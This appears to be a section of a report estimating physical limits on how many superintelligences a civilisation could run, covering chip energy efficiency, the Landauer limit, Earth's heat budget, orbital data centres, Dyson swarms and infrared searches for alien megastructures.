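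energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × energy per wire

A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch per operation. Real chips also need transistors for control, so Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switching events per operation. Each one takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, because with much less energy, heat would flip transistors at random. Each switching event also has to charge at least one wire, and in today's chips the wires probably waste more energy than the transistors.

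The central estimate of the efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this limit is about 207 times the efficiency of an H100. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, chips would reach the central estimate about 21 years after the H100, or around 2043.

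A more fundamental limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing information always releases heat. Erasing one bit, which means resetting a memory cell without keeping any record of what it held, releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, or 27°C, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in their estimate.) An H100 uses about 240 million times as much for each operation, though an operation usually erases more than one bit.

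Sandberg applies the Landauer limit to the brain. In one simple model of neurons, the brain loses about one bit each time a neuron fires, or roughly 10^11 bits per second. At body temperature, that would require at least 3 × 10^-10 W, compared with the 20 W a brain really uses. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and nobody knows how to build a mind that runs on anywhere near so little power. But it suggests that the Landauer limit leaves room for enormous improvements in energy efficiency over both brains and chips.

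Computers may also be able to use less energy than the limit, because it applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, described a reversible computer that keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs the whole calculation backwards to return its memory to the starting state. Because it erases nothing, it can in principle use arbitrarily little energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that even a reversible computer has to erase bits to correct errors and to make blank memory. It also needs memory for the intermediate results and time to run backwards. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them.

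### What the Earth and the Sun could power

On Earth, heat is likely to become a problem before the supply of energy does. All the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 W of sunlight. If computers added 1% to that, they would use 1.2 × 10^15 W, over 300 times the electricity the world generates now. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so 1% more heat raises the temperature by a quarter of 1%. That is about 0.6 K starting from the 255 K at which the Earth radiates to space, or 0.7 K starting from the average surface temperature of 288 K. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, would probably make the warming two or three times as large.

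The table uses the 51 W of a 2025 digital worker, and the same figure multiplied by a thousand and by a million:

| Power per superintelligence | Copies on 1% of the Earth's absorbed sunlight | Copies on the Sun's whole output (3.8 × 10^26 W) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 W | 2 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^24 |
| 51 kW | 2 × 10^10 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 51 MW | 2 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^18 |

Within the 1% budget, the Earth could hold more than 20 billion superintelligences at 51 kW each, or about three for every person alive. At 51 MW each, it could hold about 20 million. A billion at 51 MW would give off more than 40% as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and would warm the planet by more than 20 K before feedbacks. But a billion would fit within the budget if chips became about 43 times more efficient, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a gain of about 207 times is possible.

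The heat limit applies mainly to energy from nuclear power, fossil fuels or space. A solar panel uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so it adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers.

The Sun emits over 300 billion times as much power as the 1% budget, but exponential growth would use it up surprisingly quickly. If a civilisation started with a million superintelligences at 51 kW each and doubled the number every year, it would need the Sun's whole output after

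log2(7 × 10^21 / 10^6) ≈ 53 years

The mass of the computers is a reason to doubt that yearly doubling could last 53 years. A 2025 rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws around 120 kW. At the same weight per kilowatt, computers that used all the Sun's power would weigh about 4 × 10^24 kg, some thirteen times the mass of Mercury. The civilisation would need either much lighter computers or a larger planet to take apart.

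Growth would have to slow afterwards even if construction were instant. The next doubling would require a second Sun's worth of power within a year, but the nearest star is more than four light years away. A hundred more yearly doublings would need the power of 10^30 Suns, but in a hundred years ships travelling at almost the speed of light could reach only roughly 17,000 stars, most of them much dimmer than the Sun. Once a civilisation has filled its own solar system, the number of stars it can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

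### From satellites to a swarm around the Sun

Companies have started putting AI chips in space, though on a tiny scale. According to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*, the start-up Starcloud launched an H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small model on it. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its own AI chips, which together have about the computing power of one server. The chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down to cool.

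Sunlight in orbit is nearly constant, and Google says that solar panels there can generate up to eight times as much power as on the ground. Getting rid of heat is difficult, because there is no air or water to carry it away and a satellite has to radiate it all. Cooling one megawatt of computing takes about 13,000 square feet (1,200 square metres) of radiator, according to *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026). A superintelligence that used 51 kW would need about 60 square metres.

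SpaceX has much larger plans. In November 2026 the American communications regulator, the FCC, authorised it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites called Starmind. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the first satellite is due by November 2033 and that each will have a peak power of up to 250 kW and 110 square metres of radiators. That radiator area is about a third of what Saxena's figure implies, but radiators that ran about 30% hotter, in kelvin, could make up the difference.

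A million of these satellites would draw 250 GW at peak, enough for nearly 5 million superintelligences at 51 kW each. But a million is about 59 times the number of satellites in orbit at the start of 2026, and permission to launch them doesn't include funding. Nvidia is designing a 72-GPU system for orbit with SpaceX. TRT Haber's *Nvidia, yörüngeye veri merkezleri yerleştirmek için SpaceX ile anlaştı* reports that nobody has said how many of these systems Starmind will use.

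Computing in orbit still costs far more than on the ground. Travis Beals, who leads Google's orbital computing project, thinks running costs could become comparable by the mid-2030s, while Jeff Bezos, who owns a rocket company, has suggested it could take up to twenty years (Urbain, 2025, *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers*). Computers in orbit are therefore unlikely to run many additional copies in the first decade. Over a century they could matter a great deal, since they don't heat the Earth.

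The extreme version is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors orbiting a star, which the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960. *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, describes how a civilisation might build one by taking Mercury apart. Machines mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors and launch them into orbit, where they power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of collectors and assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, that half the material is usable, and that processing material and putting it in place takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines finish in about 31 years, and most of the material leaves Mercury in the last four.

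Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in under an hour and a half, so energy is not the obstacle. The schedule depends mostly on the five-year delay and on machines that can copy themselves without human help. If the delay were fifty years, the same sort of calculation would give more than two centuries. That is short compared with the age of a civilisation, but too slow to count as "quickly" in any sense used here. The plan also produces only collectors, so a civilisation would have to make its computers from something else.

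Bostrom considers a different machine in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10^42 operations per second. He then estimates the computation needed to simulate the mental life of everyone who has ever lived:

100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second

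Bostrom estimates that simulating human history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. Multiplying his inputs gives about ten times that, but the planet-sized computer he describes would still finish in a tiny fraction of a second. A civilisation with one such computer could simulate human history an enormous number of times.

He uses these figures to argue that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can build such computers, almost none of those that can build them run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The first would make premise D false, and the second would make something like premise C false. But the minds in his simulations are human, so a civilisation might run many of them and few superintelligences, or the reverse.

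The 10^42 figure is hard to reconcile with the Landauer limit. If the computer were a solid ball the size of Jupiter and erased one bit per operation, it would have to reach about 1,400 K to radiate heat from its surface as fast as it produced it. A civilisation could avoid this with reversible computing or by spreading the machine out. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require that much computing power, because a machine a trillion times slower could simulate all of human mental history in under six months. At Ho and colleagues' estimated limit for ordinary chips, with 4-bit operations, the slower machine would use 2 × 10^14 W, about a sixth of the Earth's 1% budget.

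### Why a long-lived civilisation might have few

If physics allows very many superintelligences, a civilisation that still has very few after thousands of years must have collapsed, chosen not to build more, or put off using its resources.

Collapse is the simplest explanation for the lack of visible alien computing. At the 0.1% yearly risk used earlier, a civilisation lasts a thousand years on average. If it had ten settlements that each faced this risk independently, the chance of all ten failing within a thousand years would be only about 1%. But war or malicious software could spread between settlements, so the real figure could be much higher. Collapse also explains the lack of visible computing only if the machines stop too. If superintelligences destroyed the people who made them and then kept multiplying, premise D would still hold, because the machines would be the civilisation.

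A limit on the number of copies could also last, for the legal and political reasons given in the previous section, but distance would make it harder to enforce. If a settlement ten light years away broke the limit, an authority on Earth would not find out for ten years, and its response would take at least another ten to arrive. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that rules chosen before the settlers leave could still hold after contact ends, especially if the rules enforce themselves. For example, a civilisation could send out only machines built to obey the limit.

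Sandberg and colleagues mainly propose that advanced civilisations are waiting for the universe to get colder, which they call the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit takes the least energy when the heat goes to the coldest place available. In the long run that is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at about 3 K and cooling as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall below a floor of about 3 × 10^-30 K, set by the expansion itself. A joule used then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used today. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible, and could switch itself off in the meantime, would seem to have good reason to save its energy.

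This explanation for the lack of visible aliens requires some civilisations to have matured long before ours, spread over large regions, solved their internal disputes and kept rivals out. Some of them must also choose to wait, and they must be hard to see while they do. If the explanation is right, very many superintelligences may follow the first ones, but only after an extremely long delay.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics doesn't support waiting. Erasing a bit moves a fixed amount of disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this entropy has to go into the background radiation. But the universe today is full of things hotter or colder than their neighbours, and these can absorb it as well.

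An engine running on the temperature difference between a tonne of water at 87°C and another at 7°C could erase about 7 × 10^27 bits by the time both reached 47°C. This number depends only on how much the water's entropy can still increase, so it would be the same if the universe were colder. Waiting for the universe to cool helps only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Until then, stars keep burning and wasting the resource, so a civilisation that cares about the distant future should quickly take control of as much matter as it can.

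Bennett and colleagues concede that their model leaves out several effects of an expanding universe, which might undermine both their argument and the case for waiting. Still, their argument seems stronger, because it follows directly from how entropy works, while the case for waiting needs an unusual store of energy that can do work but can't absorb entropy. A civilisation might wait for other reasons, but the claimed 10^30-fold gain is not a reason to start waiting now.

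### Searching for the heat

A swarm of computers that absorbs starlight has to release the same amount of energy as heat. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, its temperature would be roughly 300 to 400 K, so it would glow in the infrared. A star with a swarm around it would therefore look dimmer than expected in visible light and brighter in infrared.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) looked for entire galaxies like this among about 100,000 surveyed with NASA's WISE telescope. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into infrared, and only 50 were bright enough in infrared to be turning more than half of it. Dust around newly forming stars also turns starlight into infrared, so those 50 probably have a natural explanation. The survey is good evidence that civilisations which use nearly all the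 light of their galaxy are rare. It provides little evidence about those that use 10%, because ordinary dust could hide them.

*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), led from Uppsala University, searched about 5 million individual stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven that seemed to give off too much infrared. All seven were M dwarfs, small dim stars that rarely have the dusty discs that might explain the excess. The team later added three more candidates.

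Astronomers soon suspected that the infrared was coming from distant galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so it can't separate a star from a galaxy very close to it in the sky. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the original seven candidates. The one near candidate G turned out to be a galaxy with an active black hole.

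Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, used older images of the other nine to check whether the infrared came from exactly where the star was or slightly to one side. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper images. In both cases, the excess infrared came from a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. At the longest wavelength imaged, star D contributed only about 2% of the light.

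| Candidates | Evidence for a galaxy behind the star |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | Confirmed by Webb images or detailed radio observations |
| B, C | Strong, from older images |
| A | Suggestive, from a nearby radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| I | None found so far |

The older images had also shown no obvious sign of a background galaxy behind candidate D, so the lack of evidence for one behind candidate I isn't much reason for excitement.

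Suazo and colleagues had underestimated how often this would happen. They calculated that a given star had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of lying close enough to a suitable galaxy, and applied that to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding to their light. Applying the same chance to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think that is too high, because other checks would have caught many of the 60, but a few coincidences could still produce the whole list.

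If every candidate is false and the search would have caught every swarm of the right kind, then we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one nearby star in 1.7 million has such a swarm. The second condition is doubtful, because Suazo and colleagues rejected many stars to remove natural sources of infrared.

None of these searches could detect the populations this report has mostly discussed. A billion superintelligences at 51 kW each would give off about 5 × 10^13 W, less than a seven-trillionth of the Sun's output. A swarm producing the infrared first attributed to candidate D would give off about 10^24 W, enough for 2 × 10^19 superintelligences. A neighbouring civilisation could therefore have built enough superintelligences thousands of years ago to meet even the highest definition of "very many" without our noticing.

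### If civilisations are rare or recent

The lack of visible swarms is part of a broader puzzle that the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950. The galaxy has over 100 billion stars, many of them billions of years older than the Sun, so where is everybody? One answer is that civilisations that could build on a large scale don't. Another is that hardly any such civilisations exist.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the second answer is more likely than people think. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for a series of factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. This hides how uncertain the factors are. In one example, nine factors of 0.1 each and 100 billion stars give an expected 100 civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is practically zero. If each factor could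 be anything from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%. A few cases with very many civilisations keep the average high.

With more realistic uncertainties, and after allowing for our not having seen anyone, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe between 39% and 85%. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin. If the true chances are anywhere in these ranges, there may be nobody nearby whose heat we could see.

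In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and three co-authors reach a similar conclusion about our surroundings from a very different starting point. They think humans have appeared surprisingly early, since many stars will last for trillions of years. They explain this by proposing that some civilisations expand very fast and take over every planet they reach, so a species like ours can appear only in places they haven't reached yet. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

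We would see a fast-expanding civilisation only briefly before it reached us, because its light would arrive only a little before its ships. Suppose a civilisation starts 100 million light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. Its first light reaches us after 100 million years and its ships after 111 million, so we could see it for only 11 million years before it arrived. At half the speed of light, we could see it for 100 million. Hanson and his co-authors infer the high speed partly from the fact that we don't see anyone, so that fact can't also count as evidence for their model. But under their model, we could see no one even if enormous civilisations filled half the universe.

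How much the failed searches should change anyone's mind therefore depends on how likely it was that there was an able civilisation in view. Suppose you start out 50% confident that civilisations able to build visible swarms nearly always do so, and that the alternative is that they never do:

| Chance that the searches covered an able civilisation | Confidence after seeing no swarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.7% |
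| 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 1% |

For civilisations that stay around one star, the first row is probably generous. If the Milky Way had exactly one, the chance that it was among the 5 million stars in Project Hephaistos would be at most about 1 in 20,000. Civilisations that fill galaxies would be much easier to find, so the survey of 100,000 galaxies is stronger evidence against them. But they might be rarer than one in 100,000 galaxies, and we are seeing most of those galaxies as they were millions of years ago.
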